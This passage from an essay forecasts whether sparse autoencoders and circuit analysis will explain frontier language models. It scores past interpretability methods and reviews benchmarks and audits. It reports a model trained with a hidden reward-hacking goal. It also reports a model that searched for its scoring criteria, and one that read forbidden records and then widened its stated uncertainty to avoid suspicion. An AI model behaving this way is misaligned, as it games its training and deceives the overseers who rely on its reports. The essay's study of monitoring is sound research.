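Only some of the saliency methods that Adebayo and colleagues tested produced maps that barely changed when researchers randomised layers of a network, so it is too broad to say this of saliency maps in general. The case still counts as a failure of full explanation because of the results of other tests.

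The third case is the soundest. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked for the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT. One neuron's top sentences were about the meaning of songs in a set of Quora questions, dated historical events in Wikipedia passages, and people taking things out of pockets and bags in novels. Annotators agreed on a pattern in the top ten sentences for 80 percent of the neurons they examined and 82 percent of random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons, but in only 14 percent of random sets of sentences. A convincing pattern was therefore no evidence that a neuron had a meaning of its own. But BERT is a small model, so this kind of explanation was unreliable from the start, and the case doesn't show a method getting worse with scale.

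The fourth case is *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* by Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023). They studied how Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model with 70 billion weights, picks the letter of the right answer in a multiple-choice test. Using techniques developed on much smaller models, they found 45 components that accounted for 80 percent of the direct push towards the correct letter. Their explanation of what the most interesting components compute held only partly when they replaced the labels A to D with random letters. Hendrycks and Hiscott rightly called the explanation partial and added that it had taken months of intensive work, but they didn't mention that the techniques for locating the components had scaled well.

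Hendrycks and Hiscott's last case is sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that SAEs did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful requests, and that the team would put less effort into basic SAE research. The team moved to other interpretability projects and kept SAEs as one of its tools. Hendrycks and Hiscott opened their essay by wrongly describing this as a retreat from mechanistic interpretability as a whole. Linear probes, the "simple baseline" that beat the SAEs, are also an interpretability method, but they are missing from the essay's list.

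Two of these five cases are early results for the methods whose future is being forecast. They are relevant to the forecast, but using them both in the base rate and as separate evidence would count them twice. Without them, three past methods remain. The list omits rule extraction, LIME and SHAP, which would have strengthened the argument, and probing, which is the clearest success. Hendrycks and Hiscott instead recommend representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped to develop. It looks for meaningful directions across many neurons at once, much as a linear probe does.

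Few people dispute that the old methods had serious flaws. The disagreement is over whether those flaws predict more failures or explain why the next attempt will be better. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar failures of feature attribution, probing and single-neuron reading, and adds that experiments on internal activations can mislead too. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a more sympathetic survey, describes many of the same flaws and presents the newer methods as a response to them.

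### Scoring the four histories

The table scores each old method on the three claims. A method gets credit for added value only if it added value at frontier scale, because that is where the new methods have to do so.

| Method | Full explanation | Added value at frontier scale | Residual use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule extraction | Failed | Failed, after some success on small networks | Survives for tabular data and small controllers |
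| Saliency maps | Failed | Failed, though they helped with some image classifiers | Survive for checking image models |
| LIME and SHAP | Failed | Failed, though they sometimes helped with small models | Survive, especially in finance |
| Probing | Failed | Succeeded at detecting misuse | Survives in frontier models |
| **Successes** | **0 of 4** | **1 of 4** | **4 of 4** |
| **Base rate** | **17%** | **33%** | **83%** |

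Dividing successes by cases would give 0 percent for full explanation, and four failures can't justify that much certainty. The table uses a standard correction, Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure:

probability = (successes + 1) / (cases + 2)

For full explanation, this rule gives 1/6, or 17 percent. It gives one half when there are no cases. The rule is correct for someone who starts by considering every possible success rate equally likely and treats the cases as independent.

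Under the same assumptions, there is a 90 percent probability that the underlying success rate lies between 1 and 45 percent for full explanation, between 8 and 66 percent for added value, and between 55 and 99 percent for residual use. The first two ranges overlap so much that the four cases provide little evidence that the two rates differ. The cases do show that residual use is much more common than full explanation.

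The numbers also depend on several debatable choices.

| Change to the scoring | Full explanation | Added value | Residual use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 33% | 83% |
| Saliency maps, LIME and SHAP count as one method | 20% | 40% | 80% |
| Misuse detection doesn't count as a success for probing | 17% | 17% | 83% |
| Saliency methods count as having added value | 17% | 50% | 83% |
| Feature visualisation and reading single neurons join the list, as failures | 13% | 25% | not scored |
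| Only use on frontier models counts as residual use | 17% | 33% | 33% |
| Rule adds half a success and half a failure instead of one of each | 10% | 30% | 90% |

There is a good case for counting saliency maps, LIME and SHAP as one history, though doing so changes the base rate little. All of them score inputs, and the impossibility theorems cover both SHAP and Integrated Gradients, so their failures aren't independent.

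The added-value figure is much more sensitive, because rescoring a single method can lower it from 33 to 17 percent or raise it to 50 percent. Someone who thinks a monitor explains nothing could decline to count probing as a success. In the other direction, Zeiler and Fergus developed a forerunner of guided backpropagation in 2013 and used it to design one of the best image classifiers of the day. If that counts as added value at the frontier of its time, saliency methods also have a success. The table above scores them as a failure because later comparisons with simpler methods were unfavorable.

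The rate of residual use falls the most, from 83 to 33 percent, if only use on frontier models counts. Three of the methods survive mainly on the kinds of model researchers first used them on, such as image classifiers and models of tabular data. For dictionaries and circuit analysis, which are tools for language models, the closest equivalent would be survival on language models in general. The test for them is stricter because it requires use on a frontier model in 2028, so 83 percent is a generous starting point.

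### When past cases beat expert judgement

*Timid choices and bold forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) attributes overoptimistic forecasts to a reliance on plans and scenarios, and interpretability researchers have many of both. There is fairly good evidence that using past cases improves forecasts, though it comes from other fields.

Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, asked experts to predict decisions in eight conflicts. Experts who relied on unaided judgement were right 32 percent of the time, little better than chance. Others listed similar past conflicts, rated how similar each was to the new one, and matched its outcome to one of the new conflict's possible outcomes. Forecasts that an administrator derived from these lists were right 46 percent of the time. Accuracy reached 60 percent among experts who thought of at least two similar cases and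 had direct experience of the closest one.

The choice of cases matters too. *Robust analogizing and the outside view* (Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer, 2012) found that for private-equity investments, a proper reference class did better than a few cases the decision maker happened to know. For film revenues, a method that accounted for each past film's similarity to the new one did better than regression models.

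The same idea applies roughly here. Probing is the closest of the four to the new methods, because researchers also use it to read the activations of language models. If probing counts as one case and each of the other three as half a case, there are 2.5 cases. The base rates become 22 percent for full explanation, 44 percent for added value and 78 percent for residual use. The weights are guesses, but any weighting that favours probing raises the rate for added value.

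Training people to use reference classes also seems to help. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, found that less than an hour of training improved accuracy by 6 to 11 percent in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. The training also covered other good forecasting habits, so the study doesn't show how much of the gain came from base rates.

Careless scoring can cancel these advantages. Green and Armstrong later compiled 26 past alarms that they considered comparable to alarm about global warming. In *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles* (2013), the statistician Andrew Gelman liked the general approach but disputed the scoring of the two cases he knew well. Green and Armstrong had scored warnings about radon in homes as wrong in direction, which would mean that radon prevents cancer, but most experts believe it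 causes thousands of cancers a year in the United States. A reader of Gelman's post pointed out that none of the 26 forecasts had been scored as accurate.

### What is wrong with the sample

The four histories have a milder version of the same fault, because rule extraction, saliency maps, LIME and SHAP, and probing are on the list for having raised high hopes and then disappointed people. A fair sample would also include methods that did what their inventors promised. The omission matters little for full explanation, since if an older method had achieved it, nobody would still be asking whether a frontier model can be explained. It matters more for added value, where a modest success could easily go unnoticed.

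The old methods also had different users. A bank that shows SHAP scores to a regulator seldom finds out whether they were misleading. Many users of dictionaries and circuits are researchers who can change an activation and see what happens. They should notice bad explanations sooner, but that doesn't make good ones easier to find.

There is also no agreed time at which to declare a method a failure. Alain and Bengio proposed linear probes in 2016, and Google and Anthropic described their production monitors in January 2026. Scoring the four methods on added value in 2021 would have given no successes and a base rate of 17 percent. Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called simple, boring and effective.

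Opinions about newer methods have changed even faster. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* dates the field's first big breakthrough, with sparse dictionaries, to 2023. It describes confusion and disappointment in 2024 and 2025, then new excitement about mechanistic interpretability, mostly due to other techniques. By the end of 2028, dictionaries will have had about five years since that breakthrough, half the time probes needed. This deadline supports an estimate below 33 percent for added value, although the similarity to probing supports a higher one.

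### Rival reference classes

A forecaster can get a much more hopeful answer by choosing different cases. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, points out that people once mocked neural networks as a dead end. Language generation was a niche topic and reinforcement learning was deeply unfashionable until 2022. Potts adds that number theory seemed irrelevant until modern encryption, and information theory until digital communication.

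All five of these fields succeeded, which gives a base rate of 86 percent under Laplace's rule. That number is worthless as a forecast because the list contains only successes, and nobody has counted the dismissed fields that stayed obscure. Potts uses the list as a reason to judge areas of research claim by claim rather than write them off whole, not as a frequency. The list also concerns fields, whereas the forecast concerns two methods. Interpretability could flourish while dictionaries disappear, just as neural networks flourished without most of the designs people tried in the 1980s.

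Potts also compares interpretability with biology, arguing that neural networks ought to be easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. Biologists, Potts adds, aren't discouraged. Hendrycks and Hiscott use biology to argue the opposite, since nobody tries to understand an organism by starting from subatomic particles. Biologists have worked out many individual mechanisms in detail, over a far longer period than the forecast allows, but they still can't predict most of what a whole animal will do. That record suggests a low probability for full explanation and a high one for narrower uses, much like the record of the four old methods, though it doesn't give a percentage.

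Potts argues that interpretability has improved AI systems, though sceptics often say it has not. He cites Zeiler and Fergus's classifier as one of many examples, and says that the discovery of induction heads led to better designs for another type of language model. He also answers the argument that any improvement from interpretability will be too specialised to last. That argument is based on Rich Sutton's "Bitter Lesson", the observation that simple methods with more computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. Potts responds that researchers who studied how models keep track of word order found better ways to encode it, which helped make today's long prompts possible.

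These examples show that studying networks can be useful, but Potts counts informal analysis as interpretability "in a broad sense". By that definition, almost any improvement that began with someone looking closely at a model would be a success for interpretability. The added-value claim holds only if a particular method beats a simpler one for similar effort.

On safety, Potts largely agrees with the sceptics. In 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively. People noticed this in its behaviour, traced the causes through informal analysis and fixed it by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as the public knows, no circuit or internal warning played a part. In August 2025 Potts wrote that he still had no success story to cite. If he were responsible for judging a model's risks, he would rely on adversarial testing in the near term and treat interpretability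 as a serious long-term investment.

No formula can choose between reference classes. *Multitudinous outside views* gives the example of forecasting how long a dictator will survive. The reference class could be all dictators, those of small countries, or those of small nuclear powers who know what happened to Gaddafi after he gave up his weapons programme. The last class has only one member. Each narrowing depends on a theory of what keeps dictators in power, so the supposedly neutral base rate already includes a judgement about the case.

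A good reference class meets three conditions. Its cases should be the same kind of thing as the case being forecast, so methods are better evidence than fields. The rule for including cases should not depend on their outcomes, and those outcomes should be known. The four histories meet the first condition, fail the second in part, and meet the third as well as can be expected, given that probing's score changed within five years. The list of once-dismissed fields fails the first two. The biology comparison is useful mainly as a reminder that partial success is common.

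### The starting probabilities

The forecast for both sparse dictionaries and circuit analysis therefore starts at 17 percent for full explanation, 33 percent for added value and 83 percent for residual use. Some adjustments would raise the 33 percent figure and others would lower it, but they are too rough to justify a change. The 83 percent figure is the most likely to be too high.

The two methods share many assumptions and researchers, so they may well succeed or fail together. The chance that at least one would provide a full explanation is 31 percent if their outcomes are independent and 17 percent if their outcomes are always the same.

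With a one-in-six chance of a full explanation, it is reasonable to follow Hendrycks and Hiscott's advice and make no safety plan that depends on one. The one-in-three chance of added value is too high to assume failure, and whether it justifies the effort depends on how valuable a success would be.

Four loosely similar cases are a weak basis for a forecast, so evidence about the new methods themselves should move these numbers quickly. A result that is twice as likely if a claim is true as if it is false would raise the claim's probability from 17 to 29 percent for full explanation, from 33 to 50 percent for added value, and from 83 to 91 percent for residual use.

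## How much of a frontier model do sparse dictionaries capture?

In 2024, researchers at OpenAI replaced the activations at one layer of GPT-4, then a frontier model, with a sparse dictionary's approximation of them. GPT-4 then predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute. Dictionaries therefore miss much of what a large model uses. Anthropic still finds them useful for auditing new models, so whether they succeed again depends on what is claimed for them.

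### More concepts than neurons

Researchers use sparse dictionaries because many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) bases the method on two hypotheses. The linear representation hypothesis is that a network represents each concept as a direction, meaning a particular mixture of neuron activations. The superposition hypothesis adds that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using almost perpendicular directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Olah and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated superposition in very small networks and showed that a network can also compute with concepts stored this way.

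Suppose a layer has two neurons and must represent three concepts: French, computer code and sarcasm. It could give them the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which point to the corners of a triangle. A later layer reads a concept by multiplying each activation by the matching number in the concept's direction and adding the results. If only French is present, the activations are (1, 0), so the reading is 1 for French and −0.5 for each of the other two. A neuron that replaces negative numbers with zero then removes the −0.5 readings.

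If French and code are both present, the activations add to (0.5, 0.87), and each concept gives a reading of only 0.5. Superposition therefore works best when few concepts are present at once. It also explains why single neurons are hard to interpret, because the first neuron's activation changes with all three concepts. A layer with thousands of neurons has room for far more directions, with less interference between them.

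### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE tries to recover these directions without labelled examples. Researchers record a model's activations on a large amount of text and train the SAE to compress and rebuild them:

1. The encoder calculates how active each direction i in the dictionary is, given the model's activations x. Negative results become zero: fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · x + cᵢ).
2. The decoder adds up the active directions, each in proportion to its activation: x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ.
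3. Training adjusts the encoder (eᵢ and cᵢ) and the decoder (dᵢ and b) to make the following loss as small as possible, where every dᵢ has length 1:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which pushes the SAE to represent each activation with few directions. Researchers choose λ, which sets the weight of this penalty.

This example uses the three directions above, with eᵢ = dᵢ, cᵢ = −0.1, b = 0, λ = 0.2 and model activations of (1, 0.2). The encoder gives 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 for French and zero for code and sarcasm, so the reconstruction is (0.9, 0). The squared error is 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05, the penalty is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and the loss is 0.23. A perfect reconstruction would need 1.12 for French and 0.23 for code, and its penalty alone would bring the loss to 0.27. Training therefore favors the simpler, less accurate description,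 so some of the inaccuracy of dictionaries is deliberate.

The penalty also shrinks the French activation from 1 to 0.9. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) avoided this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k most active directions. A transcoder is similar to an SAE but approximates what one part of a layer computes from its input, which makes it better suited to tracing circuits.

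### From a one-layer model to production models

In 2023 Anthropic's researchers got readable directions from a language model with a single layer, but a major worry was that the method would not work on large models. Templeton and colleagues largely resolved that worry in May 2024 by applying the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million directions on its middle layer, with fewer than 300 active on a typical piece of text. One direction became active for both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although they had trained the dictionary only on text.

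In a sample of 10 million tokens, 2 percent of the directions in the smallest dictionary and 65 percent of those in the largest never became active, which left about 12 million in use in the largest. A month later, Gao and colleagues showed that this was fixable. They trained a dictionary of 16 million directions on GPT-4, using 40 billion tokens, and only 7 percent of its directions were unused.

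The computing needed to train a dictionary is harder to reduce. It grows with the number of directions times the amount of training text, and Gao and colleagues found that the text needed to fully train a dictionary on GPT-4 grows roughly as the number of directions to the power 0.65. A dictionary ten times as large would need about 4.5 times as much text and 45 times as much computing. Larger models also needed larger dictionaries to reach the same accuracy. Unlike probes, dictionaries seem to need more computing relative to the model as models grow.

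Google DeepMind has since covered whole models, though smaller ones. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides SAEs and transcoders for every layer of the open Gemma 3 models (270 million to 27 billion weights). Most of these dictionaries have about 16,000 or 256,000 directions, and SAEs at four layers of each model have up to a million. Tools that span all the layers at once need much more compute, because their parameter count grows with the square of the number of layers, and the team trained these only for the two smallest models. According to the release announcement (Google DeepMind, 2025), the project stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained over a trillion parameters.

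By April 2026 Anthropic was using an SAE on Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, so training a dictionary on one layer of a frontier model is possible. Training dictionaries on all layers, at the size such a model may need, is a much bigger job.

### The reconstruction gap

Gao and colleagues found that their dictionary preserved 98.2 percent of GPT-4's performance on the scale that earlier studies had used. But with the dictionary in place, GPT-4 performed only as well as a model trained with 10 percent of its compute.

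The older scale gives generous scores because its zero point is the model's error after researchers set every activation at that layer to zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the intact model has an error of 2.0 and zeroing the layer raises it to 12. A dictionary that raises the error to 2.18 loses 0.18 of a possible 10 points and scores 98.2 percent. But if reducing the error from 2.18 to 2.0 takes ten times as much training compute, the model with the dictionary inserted performs only as well as one trained with a tenth of the compute. Bushnaq's estimates for other dictionaries of the period were similar or worse.

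A larger dictionary would narrow the gap but might not close it. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the reconstruction error of their GPT-4 dictionaries, and it includes a term that adding directions to the dictionary doesn't reduce. With 128 directions active at a time, that term is exp(−1.32 − 0.085 × ln 128), or about 18 percent of the variation in the activations. The exact figure means little because it is an extrapolation to infinitely large dictionaries. Gao and colleagues suggest that this remaining error could be some other kind of structure or, in the extreme case, plain noise. An explanation would be missing something unless the remainder is all noise. Allowing more directions to be active at a time reduces the remaining error but makes each description longer.

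At least some of the information that SAEs fail to reconstruct is useful. Smith and colleagues trained one probe on a model's activations and another on an SAE's reconstruction of them. The second probe scored 0.002 lower than the first on familiar kinds of data and 0.048 lower on new kinds.

The 10 percent figure for GPT-4 also comes from an easier test than explaining the whole model. It covers only one layer, and errors at several layers would probably add up. Gao and colleagues also used passages of only 64 tokens, whereas frontier models now work through long documents and chains of reasoning.

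### What the labels leave out

An explanation also needs accurate labels for the directions. A language model usually writes each label based on the texts that activate the direction most strongly, which can be misleading. Texts that strongly activated the Golden Gate Bridge direction were nearly all about the bridge, but texts that activated it more weakly included some about other bridges and tourist attractions.

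Scoring methods can miss such errors. Gao and colleagues describe a direction that became active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" got a high score, even though the direction is inactive when the word appears in other phrases. They found that this problem gets worse as dictionaries grow and their directions become more specific.

A label based on what activates a direction can also misdescribe what the direction does. In the May 2026 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, researchers asked a model for the colour of grass and found two directions that both seemed to mean "green". Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the other had no effect. The second turned out to relate to the colour codes used in programming, and suppressing it changed the model's answer when the question was about the code for green.

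The researchers then gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of similar-looking directions and asked it to pick the one in each group that affected the output. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, it scored 0.457 with only the most strongly activating texts, and 0.355 when also given the words and later directions that each candidate promoted. The test was small, but the strongly activating texts, which are the usual evidence for a label, predicted effects barely better than guessing.

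### Contests with simpler methods

Supporters could accept an incomplete dictionary if it did something useful that simpler methods didn't. Several groups tested this in early 2025, mostly on models with at most 9 billion weights, and dictionaries usually did worse than the simpler methods.

At Google DeepMind, Smith and colleagues tried to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2. Their 4,046 training examples included requests disguised with known tricks for getting around a model's safeguards, as well as harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a question about how many words a dangerous request contains. A separate test set of 3,850 examples used different sources and tricks. The team expected SAEs to do well on this set because a classifier built from a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

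An ordinary linear probe generalized better, with an AUROC of 0.999 on the new examples. No single SAE direction could fit even the training data. Combinations of around 20 directions fit it but did distinctly worse on the new examples. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Smith and colleagues couldn't tell whether the SAEs had failed to learn the right concepts or whether "harmful intent" is too loose a notion to be built from a few concepts.

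In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a broader comparison on 113 classification tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines. For each task, they picked the method that did best on one set of examples and scored it on another. They did this once with five standard methods and once with SAE probes added. With plenty of data, they picked an SAE probe for 14 tasks, but adding SAE probes slightly lowered average performance. SAE probes also brought no overall gain when examples were scarce, when one class was rare, when some labels were wrong, or when the test data differed from the training data. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers called these results "substantially more negative" than those they had posted a few months earlier.

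Both studies tested detection. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) also tested steering, which means changing a model's activations to make it write about a chosen concept. It used 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models. A language model rated the steered text from 0 to 2 on each of fluency, relevance to the instruction and presence of the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero.

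| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of retraining | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |
| SAE, direction chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, direction chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

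Difference in means is a very simple method that subtracts the average activations for texts without a concept from the average for texts with it, and uses the result as a direction. It beat SAEs at both detection and steering, even though the concepts came from the labels of SAE directions. Bad labels explain most of the SAEs' poor detection score, since choosing directions with labelled examples raised it from 0.695 to 0.917. The same change slightly lowered the steering score, so bad labels don't explain that result.

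*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) partly rebuts this result. Jørgensen and Hansen matched SAE directions to the tags on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and kept the 50 best matches among directions that seemed likely to affect the output. When they tuned the steering strength for each direction, SAEs came close to LoRA on the same benchmark but still did worse than prompting. Some directions in a dictionary clearly steer well. But Jørgensen and Hansen selected concepts for which the dictionary had a good direction, and a user who needs one particular concept can't do that. Their procedure also requires labelled data, which SAEs were supposed to make unnecessary.

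### The hidden-goal game

Unlike someone building a classifier, an auditor hasn't been told what to look for. In March 2025 Samuel Marks and others at Anthropic published the auditing exercise that Amodei later described. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden goal of getting high scores from the automated scoring system used in its training, including by exploiting that system's errors. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the goal.

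Three of the four teams found the model's hidden objective. They had access to the model's weights and training data, and between them they used SAEs, analysis of the training data and attempts to get the model to reveal the objective. The fourth team could only converse with the model and did not find the objective.

This is the most realistic of the 2025 tests, but it doesn't show that dictionaries made the difference, because the successful teams also had the training data. A semantic search of that data, which finds passages by meaning and needs no access to the model's activations, was a good baseline. The search had an advantage because Marks and colleagues had deliberately added documents about the scoring system's errors to the training data. A goal that arose by accident might leave no such documents.

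Researchers had used SAE directions to remove gender bias from a classifier. Deleting gendered words from the text turned out to work well too, so the earlier result is somewhat weaker evidence for the usefulness of dictionaries than it first seemed.

### Dictionaries in pre-release audits

The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes how Anthropic used an SAE during the model's training. The company picked out directions for worrying concepts, such as deception, unsafe behaviour and cheating on tasks. It regularly sampled transcripts from training and flagged those in which one of these directions was more active than in 99 percent of a comparison set. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and removed the uninteresting ones, such as those in which the model was only reading about deception. Staff reviewed the most worrying groups.

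In one flagged transcript, the model searched the file system for the criteria it would be scored on, and a direction labelled "strategic manipulation" was active. In another, a direction for guilt and shame was active while the model emptied some files it had been told to delete. It did this because a bug had left the tool for deleting files out of the training exercise. Anthropic worried that training on such cases could teach the model to ignore restrictions, and it fixed some of the problems the monitoring uncovered.

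SAEs also gave evidence about intent. An early version of the model had instructions not to read certain database records, but an overly broad search returned the answer to its task. The model submitted that answer and widened its stated uncertainty to avoid suspicion. No worrying directions were active when it wrote the search, which suggests that it found the answer by accident. Directions for cheating became active once the answer appeared. However, the model had also written out its reasoning about avoiding suspicion, so a person reading the transcript could have caught the cover-up without an SAE.

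Other results show that this is far from understanding the model. When the model was searching for login credentials, strengthening a direction for "unsafe and risky code" made it refuse to continue, while weakening the same direction made it do the task by ordinary means. Both changes stopped the bad behaviour, so the label alone would not have predicted the effect of either. Anthropic also had difficulty tracing changes in behaviour during training to particular internal representations. In some cases it found the cause with a simple text search of the training data.

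Anthropic presents the flagged transcripts as case studies and doesn't compare the SAE with a language model that reads the same transcripts. The episodes are therefore good evidence that a dictionary can be useful on a frontier model, but they only weakly support the claim that it finds things a simpler monitor would miss.

SAEs are hard to use on long transcripts. If 100 directions are active on each token, a reply of 1,000 tokens produces 100,000 activations to interpret, many of them about grammar or individual words. In the June issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), researchers called SAEs valuable for studying safety problems but "unwieldy" for this reason. They tried averaging the activations over a whole reply before training the SAE, which would leave 100 to interpret in this example. On a model with 7 billion weights, a judge preferred the averaged descriptions for completeness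 77 percent of the time. But these descriptions were less specific. The judge used them to pick the right reply from ten in 74 percent of cases, compared with 95 percent for descriptions from ordinary SAEs.

### Finding what nobody looked for

Defenders of dictionaries can accept most of these results, because the 2025 comparisons tested every method on concepts chosen in advance. A dictionary may also contain a direction for a problem nobody had thought of, which a probe would miss because it detects only what someone trained it to detect.

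Smith and colleagues found a flaw in their data this way during their own negative study. One of the directions that best separated harmful from harmless requests represented question marks, and they realised that only the harmless examples contained questions. They fixed the data, which probably helped the linear probe as well. They weren't sure they would have noticed the flaw with probes alone. Kantamneni and colleagues, however, found similar flaws in other datasets by looking at the ordinary texts to which a linear probe gave the highest scores.

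Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos Preview only partly fits this defence. Most of the concepts were on a list drawn up in advance, so researchers could have used a probe to look for them, but the missing deletion tool was a surprise. To test whether dictionaries are better at producing surprises, researchers could plant several unrelated flaws in a model and have teams with and without dictionaries compete to find them.

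### The three claims

The *full-explanation claim* now looks less than 17 percent likely, which was its starting probability. It requires a frontier model to keep at least half its effective compute when sparse dictionaries replace every layer, and GPT-4 kept a tenth when a dictionary replaced one layer. That figure is from 2024 and newer dictionaries may do better, but the feature labels would also have to improve a great deal for the claim to hold.

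The *added-value claim* remains unproven for frontier models. Its starting probability of 33 percent is based largely on the success of probes at detecting misuse, but Smith and colleagues found that dictionaries did worse than probes on a similar task. This is a reason to go below 33 percent, though not close to zero, because dictionaries lost most clearly on small models and on problems that were already defined.

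Sparse dictionaries would satisfy the *residual-use claim* today, since Anthropic used one to audit a frontier model in 2026. But they must still be in use in 2028, and Anthropic may prefer another method by then.

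## How far has circuit analysis got on large models?

Sparse dictionaries can show which concepts are active inside a model, but not how the model gets from one to the next. Researchers use circuit analysis to try to trace those steps. The method's best-known early success, in 2022, explained how a model with 117 million weights handled one kind of sentence. By 2025 Anthropic's researchers could trace parts of what a commercial model was doing, but they got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

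### How researchers find a circuit

A transformer, the standard design for language models, alternates between two kinds of layer. Attention layers contain attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. MLP layers contain neurons and process each token separately. Every head and MLP layer adds its output to a running total, and the model makes its prediction from the final total.

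Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences that call for a name. One example is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. They found the circuit in five steps:

1. They chose a measure of the behaviour, the logarithm of how many times more probable the model makes "Mary" than "John". It averaged 3.56, which corresponds to a ratio of about 35 to 1.
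2. They ran the model on an altered sentence with three unrelated names, which removes the clue that one name appears twice.
3. They ran the original sentence again, but replaced one head's activations with those from the altered sentence. This is activation patching. If the measure drops a lot, the head was supplying information that the model needed.
4. They worked backwards, using the same test to find the heads that influence the ones they had already found.
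5. They replaced the activations of all the heads outside the circuit with average values and measured how much of the behaviour remained.

The circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads. Some heads detect that "John" has already appeared. Others use this to steer attention away from "John", and a third group copies the remaining name to the output. On its own, the circuit kept 87 percent of the model's preference for the right name.

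That figure makes the explanation sound more complete than it is, because Wang and colleagues left all the MLP layers in place. The model can't do the task without those layers, and the study doesn't explain what they contribute or fully explain what determines where the steering heads attend. In a stricter test, the researchers removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model, then compared the results. The results were similar when the heads were chosen at random, but a search for the worst cases found sets of heads for which they differed by 3.09, nearly as much as the original preference. A simpler circuit had also done well on the basic test, so more than one circuit can pass it.

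Knowing the mechanism did help the researchers predict a mistake. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent. They acknowledged that someone could have found these sentences without knowing the circuit.

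### From GPT-2 to Chinchilla

Chinchilla, which Lieberum and colleagues studied in 2023, is about 600 times larger. Smaller models can't do the multiple-choice task used in that study. Chinchilla picked the right letter 68 percent of the time, while a version with 7 billion weights did so 26 percent of the time, about the same as guessing.

The researchers located 32 attention heads and 13 MLP layers, out of about 5,200 components. When they replaced the activations of all 45 with activations from a question that had a different right answer, the model mostly gave that question's answer.

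It was harder to say what the components compute. Some heads attend to the letter of the right answer and copy it to the output. Lieberum and colleagues suspected that these heads look for "the Nth item in a list", and found that three directions per head were enough to reproduce how the heads choose among A, B, C and D. If the description were right, the same directions should work for other labels. With random capitals such as O, E, B and P, the directions recovered only a third to a half of the performance. With the numbers 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did poorly and the heads seemed to contribute nothing. The heads apparently respond partly to an item's position and partly to the specific letters used as labels.

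Lieberum and colleagues called the manual work "very labor intensive", though they didn't report how many hours it took, and urged researchers to automate it. Despite that effort, they explained mainly the last stage of the task, and deliberately didn't study how Chinchilla determines which answer is correct, which is what most people would want explained.

### Attribution graphs

A single head or MLP layer does many unrelated jobs, so a circuit made of such large parts can only be a rough description. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, instead built circuits from the directions in a sparse dictionary. Their method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps behind one output token:

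1. **Build a replacement model.** They train a cross-layer transcoder, whose directions stand in for the MLP layers. Each direction reads activations at one layer and can contribute to all later ones. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million directions, of which about 235 were active per token.
2. **Correct it for one prompt.** They add error nodes, which make up the difference between the transcoder's output and the real one, and copy the attention patterns from the original model. The corrected version gives exactly the original output, but nobody can interpret the error nodes.
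3. **Calculate the links.** A direction's contribution to a later one is its activation times the weight of the link between them.
4. **Prune the graph.** They remove the nodes and links with the least influence on the output. This typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes while reducing the behaviour explained by 20 percent.
5. **Interpret and test it.** They group similar directions by hand, then suppress or strengthen the groups in the original model to check the graph's predictions.

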